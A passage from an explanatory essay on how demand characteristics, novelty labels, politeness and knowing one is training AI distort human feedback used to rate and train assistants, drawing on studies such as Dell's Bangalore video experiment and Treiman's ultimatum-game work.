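Participants also need a strategy for adapting, and this need is easier to overlook. In Tabach's experiment, 21 people wrote opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot. Twelve of them read a warning that a detection tool would check their work for AI-written text, but they were not told what such text looks like or how to avoid it. People are often in this position, knowing that somebody is watching for something but having no clear idea what to do about it. The warned and unwarned writers copied from the chatbot at much the same rate, and their writing did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured. A separate group of 251 judges, asked to pick the human-written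 piece from each pair, chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, so the warning may have had some slight effect that the measurements did not pick up. With only 21 writers, neither result is firm.

Similarly, when the moderator at the clinic asks a patient for "useful feedback," the patient may want to help without knowing whether a high or a low rating would be more useful. If a developer instead shows the patient two answers and mentions that one comes from the version he has just finished, she knows which choice would please him.

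### Two phones in Bangalore

Dell and colleagues measured how far people will go in that second situation. Over five weeks in the summer of 2011, they interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, including 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate institute. Each man watched a 21-second music video on one smartphone and then on another, and said whether it looked better on one of them or the same on both.

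In the first experiment, the phones, the settings and the video were identical. The interviewer introduced herself as a computer scientist trying to improve video players. She said both phones would play the same video, but pointed to one and said it used "my new player". She asked for an honest opinion. The order of the phones was random, and each interview took two or three minutes.

Two women conducted the interviews. One had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke Kannada, the local language. The other was a white foreigner who had been in Bangalore for about a month. The students spoke English with either of them, but the local interviewer had to translate between the drivers and the foreigner.

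| Identical videos | Preferred the interviewer's | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer and translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 56 |

Only 56 of the 200 men correctly said that the videos looked the same. Of the rest, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of about 2.5 to one. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The ratio was highest, at five to one, when the foreigner interviewed the drivers. Chance could explain the students' smaller preference for the local interviewer's phone, as well as the differences between the groups in this experiment.

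A developer who collected preference pairs this way would get worse data than the table suggests, because many comparison forms have no button for "no difference". On such a form, the 56 men who correctly reported no difference would also have had to pick a phone.

In their second experiment, Dell and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when one option is plainly worse. They cut the resolution of one video from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90, which leaves about one pixel in 28, and halved its frame rate. Some of the men heard that the degraded video was running on the interviewer's new player, while others heard nothing that linked her to either phone.

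| One degraded video | Preferred the degraded one | Preferred the good one | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, nobody's player | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's player | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's player, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, nobody's player | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's player | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Eight percent of the drivers chose the degraded video when it wasn't associated with anyone, and 54% did when it was associated with the foreigner. In the second case, 27 drivers chose the degraded video and 19 chose the better one. That split is too close to even to show that drivers as a group would favour the worse video, but the change from 4 against 38 in the first case is far too large to be chance. The students were less affected, though the share who chose the degraded video still rose from 2% to 20%, even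 though they were graduate students in science and the picture had lost most of its detail. Two versions of an AI assistant usually differ much less than those two videos did.

The foreigner's results favour the bad video and the local interviewer's favour the good one, so if only one of the two women had interviewed the drivers, the conclusion would have depended on which one. The difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, however, and its cause is uncertain. The drivers saw the foreigner as having higher social status, but she also came with a translator, so each driver faced two people instead of one. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. Dell and colleagues also point out that status works differently elsewhere, since people in rural Kenya have been suspicious of outside researchers.

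The phrase "my new player" also makes the result harder to interpret, because it revealed both that the player was hers and that it was new, while the interviews without a link included neither fact. Some men may have wanted to please the woman who made the player, while others may have assumed that a new player would be better than an old one.

### What the men said about their choices

The participants' reasons sounded convincing. One student, who had watched the same video twice, told the interviewer that her player was "having a better frame rate", which reduced the blur. Another thought the interviewer's version was smoother and less pixelated where strong colours met. A driver praised the colours and asked whether the new player would be sold.

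Dell and colleagues concluded that many of the men had come to believe in the difference and were not merely hiding their real opinion. This is plausible because people who expect an improvement look for one, and there is always something to notice in a video. But people can also invent reasons to support a polite answer. One participant, who apparently thought there was a right answer, said he had given his honest opinion and added, "please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one".

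The label is the same whether a patient is hiding her opinion or has really changed it, but the difference matters in practice to the clinic. She might reveal a hidden opinion on a private form, whereas a patient who now sees an improvement would report it there too. In either case, a detailed explanation is weak evidence that a preference is sound. A team that keeps only the ratings with written reasons would have kept the student's remark about the frame rate.

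### Expecting a better product

Beliefs about a product can change how people use it as well as what they say about it. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) led participants in a typing study to believe they were evaluating a research-based keyboard. The belief raised their ratings of the experience and improved their typing. Iarygina and colleagues concluded that even fully automated experiments are vulnerable to demand characteristics. Researchers have often assumed that demand characteristics mainly affect opinions, and that having a computer run a study protects it from some of the experimenter's influence.

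Their second experiment concerned a well-known illusion in virtual reality, in which people feel that a virtual body is their own. The researchers ran it as a thought experiment whose design hinted at the hypothesis. Participants gave the answers that the hypothesis predicted, even though they had not experienced the illusion. So people may report feelings they never had, as well as type better because they expect to.

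Better performance in a test of an assistant would be hard to recognise as a bias. A patient who believes she is using an advanced system may phrase her question more carefully and give more detail, and she may get a better answer as a result. Her thumbs-up would be accurate, but the developer would overestimate how well the assistant serves patients who type only three words. Usage logs from a pilot project could be biased in a similar way, since Dell and colleagues cite a study of field trials in which participants changed how they used a system partly to give the researchers good data.

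Such expectations may especially affect how people judge AI systems. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles and told some of them that an adaptive AI was supporting them. No AI was involved, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, the researchers found a placebo effect: the description alone changed what people expected of the system and how they judged it.

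Calling a product "new" can have a similar effect, even without any claim about how the product works. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people four pairs of products: two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour or font, and in that one was labelled "old" and the other "new". The researchers varied the order and swapped the labels between the two designs, so that a liking for one colour could not produce a general preference for the new version.

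Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". This is the highest figure for any of the products, so it is not necessarily the figure for chatbots. With 48 participants, it is also uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, and the largest of several results tends to be partly due to luck. Ratings changed less than preferences. The "new" label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. With the chatbots, ratings depended on which version a person preferred, and people rated that version up to 11.6% higher than the identical alternative.

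That last result matters for anyone who uses ratings to confirm a choice between two models. A participant who has decided she likes one chatbot better will probably rate it higher, even if its answers are no better. Her preference and her rating may both come from one early impression, even though they look like two pieces of evidence.

As in the keyboard study, the label had some effect on performance. People missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse, and their error rates with the "new" keyboard were up to 7.2% lower. Ma and colleagues also measured technology readiness, a person's inclination to adopt new technology. The label still affected the judgments of people with high technology readiness, so recruiting experienced users would probably not have helped.

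Sometimes people prefer the old version. HSE University's *Overcoming Baby Duck Syndrome* describes users who judge every later interface against the first one they knew, as a duckling follows the first creature it sees. In the university's experiment, using an updated interface again was enough to improve people's opinion of it. Ma and colleagues' participants had never used the version called "old", but a patient who has used the clinic's assistant for a year is already familiar with the old version. New and long-standing patients who compare the same two versions might therefore give the clinic opposite results, and neither result would show which version gives better answers.

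### When telling people the hypothesis changed little

A much larger study found no sign that participants adjust their answers to fit a hypothesis. In experiments with more than 12,000 people, published in 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants what the researchers expected to find. According to Tabach, this did not change the effects that the experiments measured, which suggests that demand characteristics may threaten such studies less than researchers commonly assume.

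This is strong evidence against the idea that people routinely comply as soon as they know what a researcher wants. It fits the three conditions, because explicitly stating the hypothesis makes people aware of it but gives them no reason to care. However, Dell and colleagues cite a smaller American study from 2008, by Austin Lee Nichols and Jon Maner, that also looked at participants who knew the hypothesis. Its findings suggest that demand characteristics can make effects look larger than they are.

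Several differences between survey experiments and the phone interviews could explain the contrast. In a typical survey experiment, each person answers questions about one of two versions of a text, and the researchers compare the two groups. Suppose they want to know whether patients prefer a friendly answer to a curt one. A participant who has read only the curt answer and wants to confirm the hypothesis has to realise that she should mark it down and guess by how much. The men in Bangalore had both phones in front of them and only had to point to one.

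Comparing groups can also hide a bias that would damage a training set. Suppose patients' honest ratings would average five out of seven for the friendly answer and four for the curt one. If everyone adds a point to please the researchers, the averages become six and five. The difference is still one point, so the experiment gives the right result. But a developer who counts every rating of five or more as a thumbs-up would now treat a typical rating of the curt answer as approval. Mummolo and Peterson's result is reassuring about differences between groups of strangers who each see one version, but much less so about the ratings themselves.

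The interviewer's presence probably also helped make the rickshaw drivers want to agree with her. She stood beside their vehicles and had just told them that she had made one of the players. A survey participant, by contrast, usually sits alone at a screen and answers questions from someone they will never meet, who shows no pride in the subject.

The interviewer's presence can't be the whole explanation, because the keyboard study found effects in a computerised experiment, and the main cue in the novelty study was a label. Those two studies gave people a reason to expect a better product, whereas stating a political hypothesis only tells them what somebody else thinks will happen. None of these experiments varied the interviewer's presence, the side-by-side comparison and the expectation of quality separately, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgment. My best reading of the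 pattern would be wrong if a large survey showed people two labelled products side by side and found no effect.

### Which labels from a session are most exposed

Of the labels a session produces, comparisons between an old and a new version are the most exposed to this bias. The phone interviews and the novelty study both tested such comparisons, and in both, people favoured one of two identical products. If a patient compares two answers with the developer present and knows which version is his, every condition for a changed judgment is met. Hiding which version produced each answer removes the most obvious cue. Louie and colleagues found a smaller advantage when counselling experts made blind judgments of simulated patients, which is at least consistent with that cue having an effect.

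A favourable description can raise overall ratings, as the keyboard and search engine results show, though the measured increase for the search engine was modest. The patient can't look up the answer to a question such as "How helpful was the assistant?", so she can easily give a generous one. Her ratings of severity are probably open to the same influence. When she calls the breakfast mistake minor, she may be reporting how she felt about it, or responding to how much the test seemed to matter to the team. This is an inference, because no experiment described here measured severity ratings.

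Specific factual corrections should be less exposed to this bias, although none of these studies tested them either. According to her letter, the patient may have only water after eleven, and wanting to please the moderator gives her no reason to say ten. A nurse can check what she says against the clinic's instructions. Dell and colleagues advise researchers to ask for facts rather than opinions, citing a study of Indonesian health centres that recommended asking patients about events and behaviour. The clinic could ask, "When would you stop eating?" If the patient says she would have breakfast, the team knows the assistant misled her, even if she rates it highly.

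However, it is not enough for a question to have a right answer. In Bangalore, more than half of the drivers who spoke to the foreigner chose the video that was objectively worse. The patient can hold to her correction because she can read the time from the letter in her hand. If she had to rely on her memory of last year's test, a confident assistant and a proud developer might well persuade her that she had misremembered.

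Cues can also affect whether a patient makes the correction at all. If she thinks the team wants a success, she may notice the wrong time and let it pass, and the record will then contain no error to check. A moderator who asks after every answer, right or wrong, whether it agrees with the letter gives her an equal chance to object each time. If he asks only when he has spotted a mistake himself, she will soon learn that his question means the answer was wrong, and her corrections will partly reflect what he noticed.

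## How politeness and the wish to look good change feedback

Even if the clinic's moderator gives no hint of what the team hopes to find, a patient may soften her criticism of a chatbot because its developer is in the room and she doesn't want to be rude about his work. She may also want to seem like a sensible person who reads her letters and can use a chatbot. Both motives fall under social desirability bias, because being polite and seeming competent both make her look good.

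Demand characteristics work through a participant's wish to help the study, which can conflict with the wish to look competent. Suppose the moderator explains that the team wants to know where patients get confused, and this patient believed the assistant about breakfast until she glanced at the letter. She would help the study by admitting this, and a very eager participant might even exaggerate her confusion. But she would look more competent if she said she would have checked the letter anyway.

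Sometimes both motives lead to the same answer, and it is unclear how much each contributed. The drivers in Bangalore who chose the interviewer's phone may have wanted her research to succeed, or they may simply have been polite. The two biases need different remedies. Hiding which version of the assistant is new removes a cue about what the team wants to hear, but a patient can still be too polite to criticise either version. A private form lets her criticise the assistant without offending anyone, but if the form is headed "Our improved assistant", she still knows what the team would like to hear.

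### Measuring the wish to look good

In 1960, the psychologists Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a questionnaire of 33 true-or-false statements that measures how strongly a person seeks approval. Some statements describe admirable behaviour that hardly anyone always manages, such as never resenting a request for a favour. Others describe small faults that nearly everyone has, such as gossiping. People score a point for each virtue they claim and each fault they deny. Researchers can check whether high scorers also give kinder ratings.

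The score is hard to interpret because a few people really are that considerate, and ideas of good behaviour differ between countries and generations. Even an accurate score describes a general tendency, so it can't show whether a patient was being polite about one particular answer. If high scorers rate the assistant higher, they may be flattering the team, or they may be easygoing and easier to satisfy. A developer who lowered their ratings to compensate could therefore remove evidence of real satisfaction.

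Researchers can measure the effect of the situation more directly by comparing private answers with face-to-face ones. Suppose the clinic randomly assigns 100 patients to two equal groups. One group rates the assistant aloud to the moderator and gives it an average of 5.8 out of seven, while the other fills in a private form and gives it an average of 5.1. The difference of 0.7 estimates how much the moderator's presence raised the ratings, but it doesn't identify which patients were being polite. The private ratings may not match what patients really think either, because some may doubt that the form is private, rush through it, or want to think well of themselves even when nobody is looking.

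Researchers can judge candor more reliably by checking whether people report a fault that the researchers already know about. An article in the market research magazine Quirk's describes side-by-side studies that asked people the same questions in person, by telephone, on paper and on computers. The findings are not recent, since some of the questionnaires were mailed on disks. Answers were kinder and less frank when there was more human presence, and even answers on paper differed depending on whether other people were nearby. People using their own computers were the most candid, judging partly by how often they reported known problems. They may also have differed from the other respondents in other ways, so privacy may not fully explain their candor. The clinic could use the same test by counting how many patients in each group mention the wrong fasting instruction.

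### What happens to the labels

A researcher who takes a patient's polite "might be a bit off" literally will record a serious error as minor. A program that sorts messages could make a worse mistake and classify a serious correction as praise, for example if the patient types, "Thank you, that's so helpful! I think my letter might say only water?"

People seem to try harder to make a good impression on a person than on a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to engage, appease or defer to a supposedly human interviewer than to a computer one. A moderator who wants to know how bad a mistake was might therefore learn more from a form than from a friendly conversation.

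A failure can disappear from the record if the patient blames herself for it. She may decide she should have mentioned that it was a fasting test, ask again with more detail, get the right answer and press thumbs-up. In a moderated session, she might say, "Sorry, I asked it wrong", and a researcher might code this as a user error. But other patients will ask the same vague question and get the same bad advice. Developers who treat a rephrased request as implicit feedback, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues do, may find the failure in a log, but not if she gives up after one attempt. Moderators tell participants that the session tests the software, not them, partly to prevent this kind of self-blame, though it probably doesn't reassure everyone.

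People may never make embarrassing requests in a session, which leaves a gap in the labels. A patient at home might ask whether she has to mention last night's wine before a liver test, but she is unlikely to ask with a nurse watching. The team then has no examples of how the assistant handles that question. *It's only a computer* (2014), on clinical interviews with a virtual human, argues that people are less afraid to disclose things and manage their image less when they talk to such a system. If so, everyday logs should contain questions that don't come up in sessions, at least from patients who don't expect the clinic's staff to read the logs.

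People may also choose the answer they think they ought to prefer. Suppose the assistant offers patients a short answer with the fasting time and a thorough one with an explanation and three warnings. In private, 60% of patients would choose the short answer, but a third of them switch when a nurse is watching because they think a responsible person would want the warnings. That leaves only 40% choosing the short answer, so the majority now chooses the thorough one.

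The developer can't always tell which choice to trust. A patient who thinks she ought to read the warnings may be right, and may later be glad the assistant included them. But if she skips them at home, the thorough answer hasn't protected her. The clinic could ask patients to plan their evening and morning using each answer, then check which led to fewer mistakes. For medical instructions, that is probably more useful to know than which answer they liked.

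### When researchers accept the bias

Some researchers doubt that they should always try to remove these influences. Ming, Heung and colleagues (2021), in *Accept or Address?*, interviewed 27 accessibility researchers about response bias. The researchers had worked with disabled people, including people who were blind, deaf or neurodivergent or had mobility disabilities.

Several researchers said that participants who saw them as trying to help responded with gratitude instead of honest criticism. Some participants focused on what they could do and left out their difficulties, a habit the researchers connected with a lifetime of having to prove themselves. Like self-blame, this habit keeps difficulties out of the record. A blind patient who struggles with the clinic's website for ten minutes before finding her fasting time may report only that she found it.

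The bias could make feedback harsher as well as kinder. Some participants praised a mediocre tool because their everyday technology was so frustrating that any improvement was welcome. Others had become pessimistic after years of well-meant inventions that turned out to be useless. Two people could rate the same assistant very differently because they were comparing it with different experiences, even if neither was trying to make an impression.

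One researcher accepted bias as unavoidable because "everything is biased because it goes through a human." Several raised the more serious objection that a researcher without a disability who calls a disabled person's answer biased may be dismissing that person's account of their own life. Others replied, in effect, that unaddressed bias makes research invalid and wastes effort on products that people praise in a study but never use.

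These interviews show what experienced researchers believe they have seen, but they don't measure how far any participant's answer departed from her real opinion. Still, both sides have a point, and the answer may depend on the kind of label. Nobody can judge better than the patient whether she felt respected, so overruling her on that would be presumptuous. But a nurse can check whether the assistant gave the right fasting time without questioning anyone's experience.

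Accepting the bias is also harder when the feedback will train a model, because a training program that receives only a thumbs-up can't allow for gratitude the way a researcher reading an interview can. To deal with this, the clinic can keep the patient's answer unchanged and record who was in the room, which Ming and colleagues recommend considering during analysis. A developer can then decide whether the rating is suitable for training.

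### Are people polite to the machine itself?

Most assistants ask for feedback in the same window where they answer. If people are polite to the assistant itself, a patient may rate it more generously even when alone.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested this idea in *Are People Polite to Computers?* People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. In the basic design, a computer gave participants 20 facts about American culture and then tested them. It told everyone that they had answered eight of the 12 questions correctly and praised its own teaching, so the polite response was obvious. Participants then rated the computer's performance, either on that same computer, on an identical one in another room or on paper.

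Nass and colleagues found that people who rated a computer on that same computer gave more positive and more uniform ratings than people who rated it elsewhere. They found the same with computers that used a voice. However, each experiment had only 30 participants, and later researchers had mixed results with other machines.

| Machine that people rated | Participants | Kinder ratings when the machine itself asked? |
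|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer with text | 30 | Yes |
| Desktop computer with a voice | 30 | Yes |
| Handheld computers and a smartphone | 25 | No; fewer likes and more dislikes |
| Life-sized virtual character | 63 | For competence, but not on three other scales |
| Smartphone | 108 | No clear difference from a second, identical phone; kinder than on people's own phones |
| Humanoid robot | 107 | No |
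| Desktop computer with text, repeated in 2022 | 132 | No |

*The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reports the study of handheld computers, and *Media Equation Revisited* reports the one of the virtual character. In the robot study, researchers in Munich had students chat with a robot for about a minute and a half, then rate it by answering questions from the same robot, another robot or a tablet. The students rated the robot no more favorably when it asked the questions itself. They weren't bored with the technology, since only five of the 107 had taken part in a robot experiment before.

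In the Würzburg smartphone experiment, participants rated the test phone lower when they answered on their own phones than when they answered on the test phone. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to be polite to their own phones too. A simpler explanation is that people feel freer to be critical on their own device, as the market research with personal computers suggested.

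*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) is the closest replication of the original design. CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the theory that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people. In the version Nass's group published in 1994, the average rating was 5.6 when given on the same computer and 4.5 when given on a different one. Heyselaar followed the original scripts with groups of 74 and 58 participants, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. The groups were large enough to rule out an effect close to the original size, but the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

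Heyselaar suggests that people are polite to technology only while it is new, which would explain why the effect has disappeared for desktop computers. The robot experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. Another possible explanation is small samples. With ten people in each group, a difference has to be nearly one standard deviation to be statistically significant by the usual test, so small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Heyselaar also mentions that people may now assume all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on both computers. That would fit the two averages of 5.7, which are close to the polite score from the 1990s, but Dutch students in 2022 may just have been more generous than Californian students in the 1990s.

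Some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs with machines that talk. In four laboratory experiments with 407 participants in total, Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, found that people rated a smart speaker more highly when they gave their ratings to the speaker itself than when they used a separate computer. Because the two conditions also used different kinds of device, politeness may not explain all of the difference.

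None of these experiments used a language model. The classic ones typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, whereas a current assistant can remember a user and adapt to her. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will respond socially to language models because the technology is still emerging and gives stronger social cues than a desktop computer. This prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people inflate their ratings.

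Research on how people treat machines in general suggests that any such politeness is weaker than politeness to a person. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 468 results from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an equally capable artificial partner, such as a chatbot, virtual character or robot. People were less generous to the artificial partners, for example sharing less money in games, and showed less moral concern, including less guilt. They also judged the artificial partners less likeable and less competent. Trust and satisfaction were much the same with both.

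So people who would spare a nurse's feelings may feel less need to spare the assistant's. This is an inference, because the studies compared different partners and didn't test whether people became kinder when a partner asked about itself. Zhou and colleagues also found no difference in how much people disclosed about themselves overall, which seems to conflict with the argument that patients will tell a machine what they hide from a person. But people also disclose plenty that isn't embarrassing, and in a usability test the patient worries about the people listening.

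*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) counted polite words in chat logs and found that users said "please" and "thank you" more often than the models did, but apologised less. Users typically said thanks in their last message, where it may only be a way of saying goodbye, and some people would type it even after a poor answer. Shi and colleagues, however, count gratitude as a sign of satisfaction when they search logs for feedback. If the patient closes with "Thanks, bye" after the advice about breakfast, a program that counts thanks this way may record a satisfied user. The clinic would do better to ignore thanks on its own and count praise only when the patient mentions something the assistant got right.

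## What people do differently when they know they are training a model

Even a patient who doesn't care about pleasing the developer or looking good may change her feedback if she knows it will train the assistant. Suppose the clinic's assistant gives her the right fasting time and adds a paragraph of reassurance she doesn't need. Normally she would close the window without rating the answer. But if she sees a notice that ratings train the assistant, she might press thumbs-down so that later answers are shorter, or thumbs-up because a more anxious patient would want the reassurance. In both cases, her rating reflects what she thinks the model should learn rather than how well the answer served her.

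In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, ChatGPT users who had written comments most often said their main motive was contributing to AI development. But a survey can't show whether thinking about this changed what they wrote. To find out, researchers have to tell some people that their choices will train a model and say nothing about it to others. The most direct experiments of this kind used a bargaining game, not an assistant.

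### Paying to teach a machine fairness

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither receives anything. A person who turns down $2 out of $10 therefore gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that such offers make them angry enough to punish the proposer.

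In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used this game to test whether people change their choices when they are training an AI. In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers. Half supposedly came from another participant and half from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair.

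Before the game, 110 of the participants learned that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 saw no webcam and heard nothing about training.

The people who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the other group did, but both groups accepted fair offers at similar rates. The reported statistics imply a gap for unfair offers of a little over a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Participants treated offers from the AI and from other people much the same, so they weren't simply being harsher towards a machine.

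However, they may have acted only out of self-interest. They expected to play against the AI later for larger bonuses, so they could have gained by teaching it to make better offers. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people whose responses would train an AI that only other participants would play against. Another 127 people expected to play against the AI themselves, and 101 heard nothing about training.

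Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the people who were told nothing, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant difference between people training an AI for themselves and people training one for others. This time, both training groups also rejected more of the offers the researchers had classed as fair. The difference came mainly from offers of $4, which suggests that some people training an AI held it to a higher standard than the researchers had set.

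Teaching fairness cost participants very little. Each person's bonus was 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. Someone who rejected every unfair offer would have lost about five cents on average, in a session that paid roughly 85 cents before the bonus. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them more. This limitation matters less for ratings, because a patient who presses thumbs-down to teach the assistant loses only the time it takes to click.

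### When the training stops

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same three researchers reported five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis. People again changed their choices to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from it.

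The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train AI. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that this second session was two or three days after the first, which lasted only about five minutes. The people who had trained an AI kept playing as they had before.

Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. The participants may also have formed an opinion during the first session about what counts as an acceptable offer, or wanted to be consistent. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that people will return to their ordinary reactions as soon as training ends. A patient who spends an hour rating answers as a "trainer" in a usability test might keep rating that way at home, and the clinic would then have no ratings unaffected by that role to compare with those from the test.

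### Training an AI or being watched

The webcam picture is a problem for the 2023 experiments because only the training groups saw it. It suggests that somebody is watching, and people may reject unfair offers more readily when they think they are being watched.

Being watched can make people act against their own financial interest. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could switch from their first answer to one recommended by an AI. Some of them learned that a member of the research team would review how they used the AI. When the recommendation differed from their first answer, people without this warning followed it 79% of the time, and the warning lowered that rate by 6.9 percentage points. The warned participants also gave fewer correct answers, although everyone's pay depended only on getting the task right.

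GovTech reports that Treiman and colleagues removed the webcam icon from the training group's screens in their later work. People still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the icon can't be the whole explanation. But people who are told that an AI will learn from their choices also know that those choices are being recorded. In a stricter comparison, researchers would tell the other group that they will record and study its choices but not use them to train an AI. This would also help with demand characteristics, since telling people about the training may suggest that the researchers expect them to act differently because of it.

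### What people thought they were teaching

The 2023 experiments suggested that people wanted the AI to treat others fairly. Treiman and colleagues also considered reciprocity, the possibility that participants trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. They proposed testing this by removing the follow-up session.

TRIADS, the Washington University institute that helped fund the research, describes a version of the experiment in which participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI after they had trained it. The results were very similar. This counts against reciprocity as an explanation, but a wish to help other participants doesn't explain the results well either, because no participant would have received a better offer. Perhaps people hoped the AI would be used elsewhere, or perhaps they gave little thought to where it would go.

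Kool has raised a similar doubt. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and he told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to offers. For some participants, these would include offers they made themselves in a follow-up session. If one of them accepts $2 out of $10, the AI learns to accept $2, and she can keep $8 when she later makes it an offer. Accepting unfair offers would therefore earn her more money in both sessions.

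Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is good evidence that participants weren't calculating how to earn the most money, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone who thought hard and decided that an AI ought to refuse unfair offers would have done the same.

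In the 2023 experiments, people also had to guess how the AI would learn, because the researchers didn't tell them. A rejection might teach the AI to make better offers, but an AI that imitates people might learn to reject offers instead. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt to what they are told about the training method. For example, people might reject more offers if they learned that the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings.

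Patients also have to guess how their ratings will be used. A patient who presses thumbs-down on a correct but long-winded answer about how long to fast probably assumes that the assistant will learn to be brief. The developer may use her rating in a way that also makes the assistant less likely to give the correct fasting time.

### Who is affected and who shares the responsibility

Economists have studied a related question with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had 161 people, mostly students, each choose 30 times between two ways of dividing points, which the researchers converted into euros. A machine-learning program then used each person's 30 choices to predict what that person would choose in a new case, and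 the prediction determined how much both players received.

The experiment tested whether it mattered to deciders who else the algorithm would affect. Some deciders learned that their choices would also help to train an algorithm that would divide money between two future participants. Others learned this too, and that they would later receive half of what the future decider received. Neither group chose differently as a result. All the deciders knew they were training an algorithm, so the experiment can't show how this knowledge changed their behaviour.

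Deciders chose equal divisions more often when they faced a 50% chance of receiving half of the future recipient's payment instead. Self-interest can explain part of this change, since they might end up on the receiving side. But about 90% of their expected earnings still depended on what the algorithm and their own choices gave to the decider, and Klockmann and colleagues found a larger change than a wish to maximise earnings would explain. They suggest that being unsure of their own position helps people see the situation from a distance.

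This seems to conflict with Treiman and colleagues' finding that people gave up money to train an AI that only others would encounter. The stakes may explain some of the difference, because participants in the dictator game earned about 13 euros on average, and fairness could cost them far more than 15 cents. Klockmann and colleagues also had only 30 to 34 deciders in each group, so they could have missed a modest effect.

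The two sets of results may be compatible, however. In the ultimatum game, people also behaved much the same whether they, other participants or nobody would meet the AI. Perhaps knowing that they are training a model changes people's behaviour, while who will meet the model makes little further difference unless their own position is at risk. No experiment has tested this explanation in both games with the same stakes.

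In a companion experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), Klockmann and colleagues varied how much of the training data came from each person. They compared the choices of 127 deciders in four groups:

| Decider's share of the training data | Whom the algorithm's decision affected | Decider's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The decider's own pair | Basis for comparison |
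| 100% | A different pair | Not significantly different |
| 50% | The decider's own pair and one other | More selfish |
| 1% | The decider's own pair | More selfish |

People who supplied 1% of the data had less influence over their own later payment, which might have led them to take more money immediately. But the people who trained an algorithm only for a different pair had no such influence, and they were not significantly more selfish than the people in the first group. Klockmann and colleagues therefore attribute the selfish choices to a weaker sense of responsibility. When many people train an algorithm, each can tell herself that her own choice hardly matters.

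If the laboratory result carries over to feedback on assistants, knowing that they are training a model should change people's feedback more in usability tests than in everyday use. In a test with twelve patients, each might feel strongly that her answers count. A patient who rates an answer at home knows that her click will join thousands of others, so she may not bother to think about what the model should learn. None of these experiments tested this prediction, and rating an answer about fasting is very different from dividing money.

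### Steering the algorithm

People have had more practice influencing recommendation systems, which choose songs, videos or products based on their past behaviour. Someone might skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want a week of similar songs, or "like" a video that bored her because she wants more from its creator.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe this behaviour with a simple model. When a naive user receives an item z, she chooses the behaviour b that gives her the most immediate satisfaction, U(z, b). A strategic user takes account of how her behaviour will affect the items she receives later. Over T recommendations, she chooses her behaviour to maximise the expected value of

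U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)

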